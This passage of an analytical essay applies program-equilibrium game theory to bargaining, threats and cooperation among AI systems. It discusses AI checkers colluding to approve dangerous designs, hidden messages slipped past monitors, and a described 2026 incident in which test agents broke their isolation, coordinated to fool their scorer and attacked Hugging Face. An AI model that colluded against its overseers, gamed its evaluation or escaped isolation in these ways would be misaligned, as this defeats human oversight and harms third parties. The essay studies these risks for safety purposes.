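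Some private information is in the code. If B's program decides whether to fight, its code determines the least it will accept, and A may be able to prove what that is. But B's owner can write any minimum into the program, including one far above what the owner would really settle for, so A could learn what B demands without learning how much B would lose by fighting.

Sharing all the facts might not be enough either. In the standard theory, perfectly rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate of who would win. Fearon points out that real analysts with the same information can still disagree because war is so complicated. He suspects that this complexity causes more disagreements about relative strength than secrecy does. Two AI systems with different designs could disagree for the same reason, though they could compare their calculations.

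How much this matters depends on how often secrets cause wars. Powell doubts that they explain long ones. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and by then each side usually knows the other's strength and determination well. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If Powell is right, a large share of serious conflict comes from the inability to make binding commitments, which is the cause that verified programs address most directly.

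### Disclosure on conditions

If B can prove its private facts, it may be unable to keep them secret. If B had low costs, it would prove it, so A would take silence to mean that B's costs were high. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if proving things takes a lot of resources, if A isn't sure that B can prove them, or if the evidence would also reveal something else.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the last case with two countries, A and B, on the verge of war. The following numbers fit its example. War costs each side 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute, and B wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. B can therefore expect 0.6 from war if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is strong. If A offers 0.6, B accepts in either case and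 A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.3, only a weak B accepts, but A gets 0.5 on average. A therefore offers 0.3, and a strong B goes to war. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), gives the general threshold for taking this risk. With these numbers, A takes it whenever it thinks B is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong.

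A strong B could let A's inspectors in, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. A would then offer 0.6 and attack the weak point anyway. If that attack took 0.05 from B, B would end up with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it would get on average from war. So B keeps its secret and fights, although both sides know better outcomes exist.

The remedy is for B's program to let the inspectors in only if A's program will provably offer a strong B 0.65 and leave the weak point alone. A then gets 0.35 from a strong B instead of the 0.2 it would get from war. A weak B can't claim the higher offer, because the inspectors would see that it is weak.

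The general model works as follows:

1. Each party learns its own private facts and submits a program.
2. Each program reads the others and decides which parties to disclose its facts to. It can stay silent but can't lie.
3. Each program chooses an action, using whatever the others have disclosed to it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this game. In equilibrium, the parties can reach any achievable outcome that gives each party, whatever its private facts, at least the payoff the others could hold it to while keeping their own facts secret from it. The proof adds disclosure to Tennenholtz's construction. Matching programs share all their private facts with one another, even when they must punish another party, but share none with the party they are punishing.

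Private information need not cause any waste if the parties can verifiably disclose it. Without verified disclosure, they can only reach outcomes in which no party would gain by lying about what it knows, and in some kinds of bargaining none of these outcomes is efficient.

Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof, ordinary unravelling would prevent the war. But revealing facts selectively doesn't always achieve as much as conditional disclosure. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, two firms bid in an auction and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm privately knows its value for the good, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium neither firm reveals its value, and a firm that values the good at 0.8 bids 0.32 and earns 0.32 on average. If both disclosed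 their values under an agreement that the lower one bids nothing and the higher one bids a token amount, the same firm would average almost 0.64. Conditional disclosure can sustain this agreement, unlike the alternatives that DiGiovanni and Clifton consider.

The proof requires the programs to have identical texts, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, their version discloses its facts without checking the other program, so it can reveal them to a party that intends to exploit them. A party that departs from the agreement can gain up to about 11 per cent of the game's largest payoff when ε is 0.05, and up to about 2 per cent when ε is 0.01.

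The theorem assumes that programs can show their conditions without revealing private information. In practice, a party that shares all its source code may reveal that information before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the information in a separate module, or letting copies of the systems inspect each other in a sealed environment. A neural network may have no such module. Independently developed systems may also fail to understand each other's conditions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises this problem for the whole family of methods.

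### The price of being understood

The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI system with general abilities like those of humans could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart is satisfied about its commitments. That much access would also let the counterpart learn a good deal about the system besides its commitments.

Knowing the least that a party would accept is especially valuable to the other side. Suppose that in the earlier case, where A doesn't know B's costs, A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that they are high. Demanding 0.9 would earn A 0.66 on average, so it demands the safe 0.7, and B keeps 0.3. If A could read B's code and see that the costs are high, it would demand 0.9 and leave B with 0.1. B would lose two thirds of its share without any war being avoided.

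Refusing to disclose may not protect B. If B's costs are low, it gets 0.3 whether or not it proves them, so it loses nothing by proving them. If every low-cost B does this, A can infer that a silent B has high costs and demand 0.9. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of games in which a party that learns everything about another leaves the other only the minimum it would accept. It also finds that, in some equilibria, the party with the secret can be worse off than if it had no way to prove anything.

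An AI system might therefore refuse to let another inspect it even when a good deal is available, and might prefer that nobody develop ways to verify AI systems. But refusing can prevent cooperation, because a program such as FairBot defects against any program it can't prove will cooperate. Disclosing only a small negotiating program that contains nothing about its owner's costs would work for a fixed exchange, such as lending equal amounts of capacity, but not when the fair terms depend on those costs.

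### Threats and refusals

A proof that a program will do something is equally good evidence whether the action helps or harms the other party. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 argument that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly committing to a conditional choice, which then serves as a threat.

Suppose the first data centre can launch an attack that would make the second lose 5 units and the first lose 1. It demands 3 units for not attacking. Ordinarily the second centre could ignore the demand, because once it has refused, the first centre would gain nothing by attacking and would lose 1 unit. But if the first centre installs a program that provably attacks unless it receives the money, the second does better to pay 3 than to lose 5. The folk theorem for program games allows this outcome just as it allows mutual cooperation. Because the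 attack can reduce the second centre's payoff to −5, there can even be an equilibrium in which it pays 4.9 units just to avoid being attacked.

The second centre can respond by installing a program that provably never pays. The table shows the results, with the first centre's payoff listed first.

| | Second centre pays if threatened | Second centre never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **First centre makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
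| **First centre commits to the threat** | 3, −3 | −1, −5 |

Threatening a centre that never pays only loses the first centre 1 unit, so it does better not to threaten. If the first centre's program threatens only those that it can prove will pay, the second centre is never threatened and loses nothing by refusing. Being easy to read then protects the second centre, because its refusal deters threats only if others can verify it.

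The first centre may commit itself before seeing the second centre's refusal. With these payoffs, it expects to gain from committing if it thinks the second centre is more than 25 per cent likely to pay. The second centre gains from refusing if its refusal reduces the chance of a threat by more than 40 per cent. Both can judge their policy worthwhile and install it. The second centre then refuses to pay and the first attacks, so the first loses 1 unit and the second loses 5, although both programs behaved exactly as proved. This commitment race leaves them worse off than a failed deal would. A safe Pareto improvement could replace the attack with something less destructive, but only if both sides had agreed to it beforehand.

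Two parties can also end up in conflict when neither intends extortion, because each may refuse to give in to threats but define a threat differently. Suppose the first centre owns a power line that the second has used free of charge for years. The first now demands 3 units a year towards the line's upkeep and says it will otherwise disconnect the second. If the second centre treats its free supply as the baseline, the demand is a threat, and its program provably refuses to pay. If the first treats its ownership of the line as the baseline, free use is exploitation, and its program provably disconnects anyone who doesn't pay. The second centre then loses its power and the first receives no payment, even if the line is worth far more than 3 units a year to the second. To prevent this, they would have to agree on what each is entitled to if they make no deal, and do so before either installs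 a policy of never giving in.

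## What verified cooperation among AIs would mean for humans

In the usual story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by testifying against the other. If they cooperate by staying silent, both get short sentences, which is bad for everyone else if they are guilty. The payoff table doesn't show this because it covers only the two players. Similarly, a safe Pareto improvement is guaranteed to leave no one worse off only among the parties to it.

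AI developers are often in the position of the police in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Reporting then counts as defecting, and staying silent as cooperating. The company wants both systems to report, but on the standard payoffs they earn 0 each if they do and 2 each if both stay silent. If both systems follow FairBot's rule, each stays silent once it has proved that the other will.

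Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, meaning that agents coordinate on an outcome they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement they work under. They worry about collusion in safety methods such as debate, where AI systems argue against each other, and oversight, where one system monitors another. In their experiments, cooperation became possible once the programs knew enough about each other, so they conclude that developers should control how much such systems can learn about each other. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans could neither match nor detect.

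The theory shows that collusion can be an equilibrium, but mutual reporting is one too, and the theory doesn't settle which real AI systems would reach. Levine's warning about detection is not a proven result. If the company has both programs' code, it can search for a proof that they will stay silent, just as each program does. Collusion is hardest to detect when the AI systems can understand each other's code but humans and their tools can't.

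### Why humans might be left out

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects exactly this situation. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals existing alongside humanity, and thinks the natural equilibrium is that the 20 cooperate with each other but not with humans, who can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Setting AIs against each other would then fail, as in his example:

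1. Humans ask one superintelligence to design microscopic machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips.
2. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through.
3. The checker verifies this commitment and approves a dangerous design.
4. The humans, who can't verify the commitment or see the danger, build the machines.

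In a second version, the design contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two conspiring AIs. By following the design, humans would build that superintelligence for them.

This second version deals with some of the obstacles to verified cooperation. The checker can read the program that will take control, so it would be hard for the designer to substitute another. An equal split is also an obvious bargain. But the checker still has to work out how a new superintelligence will behave, including after it has modified itself, and nobody knows whether a proof of that could exist or how long finding one would take.

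Yudkowsky also allows for reasoning about probabilities instead of proof, and weak evidence is enough if the prize is large. Suppose the checker earns 1 for reporting a bad design. If it approves the design, it gains 100 if the deal works out and loses 10 if it doesn't. Approving is better if the deal has more than a 10 per cent chance of working. The humans could lower that chance by planting false offers as tests, and if more than nine offers in ten were tests, the checker would do better to report them all. But if the prize were worth a million, a chance of about one in 91,000 would be enough. The checker might also learn to recognise the tests.

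The superintelligences' shared interest in avoiding conflict doesn't by itself explain why humans would be the ones left out, since one of them could also gain by siding with humans against the others. When any two of three data centres can divide everything between them, no pair is stable. The same could be true of two AIs and humanity if humans had enough power to be worth allying with. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends heavily on humans being unable to verify what a superintelligence will do. That is plausible if the superintelligences judge each other's code themselves, but if they use formal proofs, a human with a proof checker can verify the same statements.

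### Designing against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that designers can make collusion fragile. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists conditions that make it easier or harder:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **Effect of one honest system** | The rest can succeed without it | It ruins the scheme |
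| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| **Communication** | Any system can reach any other | A few limited channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
| **Knowledge of the situation** | Common to all | Not shared |

He thinks designers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway, because competing systems offer better alternatives and independent critics catch more mistakes. In the organisation he proposes, some AI systems suggest plans, others criticise them, humans choose, and specialised systems carry out the work while others supervise. No single system runs the whole process, and the humans don't have to trust any one system.

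Suppose each critic has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a bad plan. If ten critics decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 11 per cent, and with 20 critics it is about 1 per cent. If the critics are copies that all decide alike, that chance stays at 80 per cent however many there are.

The theory of program games weakens part of Drexler's case. Cooperation by proof works in a single decision, between differently written programs and in larger groups, so one-off decisions, variety and numbers may offer little protection against systems that can prove things about each other. Giving systems opposing goals helps if one can gain only what the other loses, because they then have nothing to bargain over. But a prize from outside their assigned task, such as the half of the universe in Yudkowsky's example, would give them something to share.

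Restricting communication and knowledge is a stronger defence, because it stops the systems from meeting the conditions for verified cooperation. They can't prove anything about each other's programs if they can't exchange them, and they will struggle to agree on terms if they can't talk. If each could change its behaviour without the other noticing, the theorem about undetectable deviations applies, and the only equilibrium in the company's checking game is for both to report.

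This defence works only while the restrictions hold. Drexler's argument is about systems that answer questions inside a structure someone has designed. It is much less reassuring about AI agents from rival companies that meet on the open internet. Some critics also doubt that such restricted systems would be useful enough to protect the world from less careful developers.

### Would they fight each other instead?

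In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky and rejected the idea that superintelligences would cooperate at all. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (2023) wrote that he was 99 per cent sure that two complex real-world systems with limited time could not achieve mutual cooperation in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. He expects AIs to remain inscrutable masses of weights forever. He accepts that modal agents such as FairBot can cooperate, but can't see how one practical AI system could prove that another would cooperate. He adds that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

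Hotz's objections are strong for large neural networks but weaker if each side discloses only a short negotiating program. Hotz also argued that people seldom use formal languages such as Lean because it is harder to search for programs in them. This is now a weaker reason to doubt that AI systems could use such languages, because AI agents have written most of a large Lean formalisation of these games.

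His case is strongest on the question of whether the disclosed program is actually in control. Two rebel systems running on whatever machines they could seize would have no jointly built hardware and no neutral party to enforce their agreement. They would also struggle to show that they would keep the agreement after rewriting themselves.

Even without proof of one another's future behaviour, superintelligences might not always defect, since repeated dealings, similarity or good predictions can also support cooperation. Humans wouldn't be safe even if Hotz were right. He thinks it's good that AI systems will stay inscrutable, but superintelligences that couldn't make binding agreements might fight over the resources people need to live.

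### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without proving anything about each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

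The collaboration began mostly among agents whose tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. They wanted a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents took on the job of coordinating others, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks and vetoing each other's actions, though these sometimes failed and the agents came into conflict. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

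Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task, so that others could learn from the result. Duclaux and colleagues cite this as cooperation that appeared individually irrational, but the sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff.

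The incident is poor evidence about how AIs with conflicting goals would treat each other, because these agents all had the same goal and a method that worked for one could have worked for many. The agents were also very similar, since about 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were instances of a single research model and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with others in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. The incident didn't test whether an agent would keep an agreement it could gain by breaking, and the agents were not superintelligent.

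The agents' motives are also somewhat uncertain. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

The incident nevertheless counts against Hotz's expectation that inscrutable systems will defect. It fits Drexler's list fairly well, because the agents were similar, could see much of what the others were doing, and didn't need everyone to join in. But it also shows how much depends on isolation, which OpenAI intended but failed to achieve.

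### Superintelligences that check each other

One proposal would have superintelligences verify each other on humanity's behalf. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, describes several very different superintelligences, each sealed in its own "box". They can't talk to humans or directly to each other, and can only make submissions through a shared, recorded interface. The protocol works as follows:

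1. Each system gradually modifies itself to become aligned, and the others vote on every change.
2. When it believes it has succeeded, it submits a proof in ordinary language. Outside monitors attach a description of its current hardware and software.
3. The others accept the proof or point out a flaw. They gain reputation for correct judgements and lose it for incorrect ones.
4. A system leaves its box if it has a high reputation and several other systems with high reputations have accepted its proof.

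Humans don't check the proofs, because people might not understand the proofs, the superintelligences could trick them, and contact with humans would give the systems a way to influence the outside world. Instead, a judgement counts as correct if it matches the majority view of the largest group of systems that tend to agree with each other. Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students claiming to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre and asks each one which tyre it was. Four students who each picked a tyre at random would all name the same one only once in 64 times.

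The proposal assumes that people can build superintelligences that differ enough from each other and can box them securely. It also assumes that the systems want to be released, can align themselves, and converge on the truth as they become more intelligent. They would also have to converge on the meaning of "aligned", which they are supposed to infer from how people use the word.

Agreement without communication is weak evidence of honesty if the systems can predict one another. Students who are lying might all say "front left" because it comes to mind first. Superintelligences could similarly converge on a simple policy such as accepting every proof, and each would then gain reputation by voting with the majority. Negozio tries to prevent this by denying the systems enough memory to simulate each other. But the description attached to each proof may let another system reason about the proof's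 author without simulating it.

Hidden messages are another risk. Negozio offers large rewards for reporting them and treats an undetected message as one that nobody received. But the intended recipient could understand a message and choose not to report it. If the proofs were formal, a simple proof checker could replace the vote, but somebody would have to define alignment precisely enough to prove it.

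### Promises between people and AI systems

People have no source code to show an AI as proof that they will keep a promise. Suppose a developer promises an AI system 100 hours of computing time if it reveals an undiscovered fault in itself. Once the developer knows about the fault, they gain nothing by keeping the promise, and the AI can't inspect their mind.

The developer can back its promise with something the AI can inspect. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions, as well as software, among the "programs" that players can use to commit themselves. Bylaws are easy to read, but directors can change or ignore them. A short program that already controls the 100 hours and releases them when an agreed test confirms the fault would be a firmer commitment, as long as the developer can't switch it off.

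However, the AI may learn nearly everything it knows about the outside world through channels the developer controls. The bylaws could be forged, and the whole offer could be a test. The AI may therefore have to rely on the developer's track record with smaller promises. That could be enough for a small bargain, but the AI would need much better evidence if much more were at stake.

A superintelligence might also be able to predict people very accurately. This would help honest people win its trust, but it wouldn't protect them. If the AI can tell that a person will cooperate whatever it does, it earns 3 by defecting. People are safer if their cooperation depends on what the AI will do, so they need to be able to check the AI.

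People can check an AI's proof about its future behaviour even if the proof is too long for anyone to read. A proof checker can be a fairly small program that people can inspect, and several teams can write their own checkers and run them on separate machines. People then have to read only the proved statement and the definitions it uses.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no output of such a system could be both powerful enough to save the world and safe for humans to use after checking it. This is a serious objection to plans that depend on their physical effects, because a proof about those effects is only as good as its model of the world, which the AI may understand far better than its human checkers do. The objection is less serious for a narrow statement such as "this program sends no command that isn't on this list". A deceptive AI would do better to suggest a statement that sounds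 safe but permits harm than to attack the proof. People should therefore write the statement themselves and, like FairBot, refuse to cooperate without a proof. They can keep refusing only while they control something the AI needs, such as the hardware it runs on.

### Treaties between states

Levine notes that humans make commitments credible with devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. Audits between rival states are difficult because inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying may also learn its secrets. Suppose two states agree not to train any AI system above a certain size. They could jointly build a machine that reads the records of both states' data centres, reports only whether each state is within the limit, and then erases the records. If the machine's program is short, both states can prove in advance what it will report for any set of records.

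The machine could still be wrong about the world, because it would receive no records from a secret data centre and a state could tamper with the meters that produce the records. Inspectors or satellites would have to look for secret data centres and tampering. The machine also couldn't force a state to comply. Each state could place something valuable under the machine's control, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement, but this wouldn't deter a state that expected the breach to give it a decisive and permanent advantage.

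A superintelligent inspector could weigh evidence that no fixed rule covers, which would make broader treaties possible. But if each state used its own superintelligence to inspect the other's, the treaty would depend on two AI systems reporting each other's faults, like the company's two checkers. Both could report full compliance while pursuing their own bargain. Levine mentions that an international agreement could one day maintain a ban on superintelligence. For such a treaty, a simple program and human inspectors would be safer, even if they missed some violations that a superintelligence would catch.
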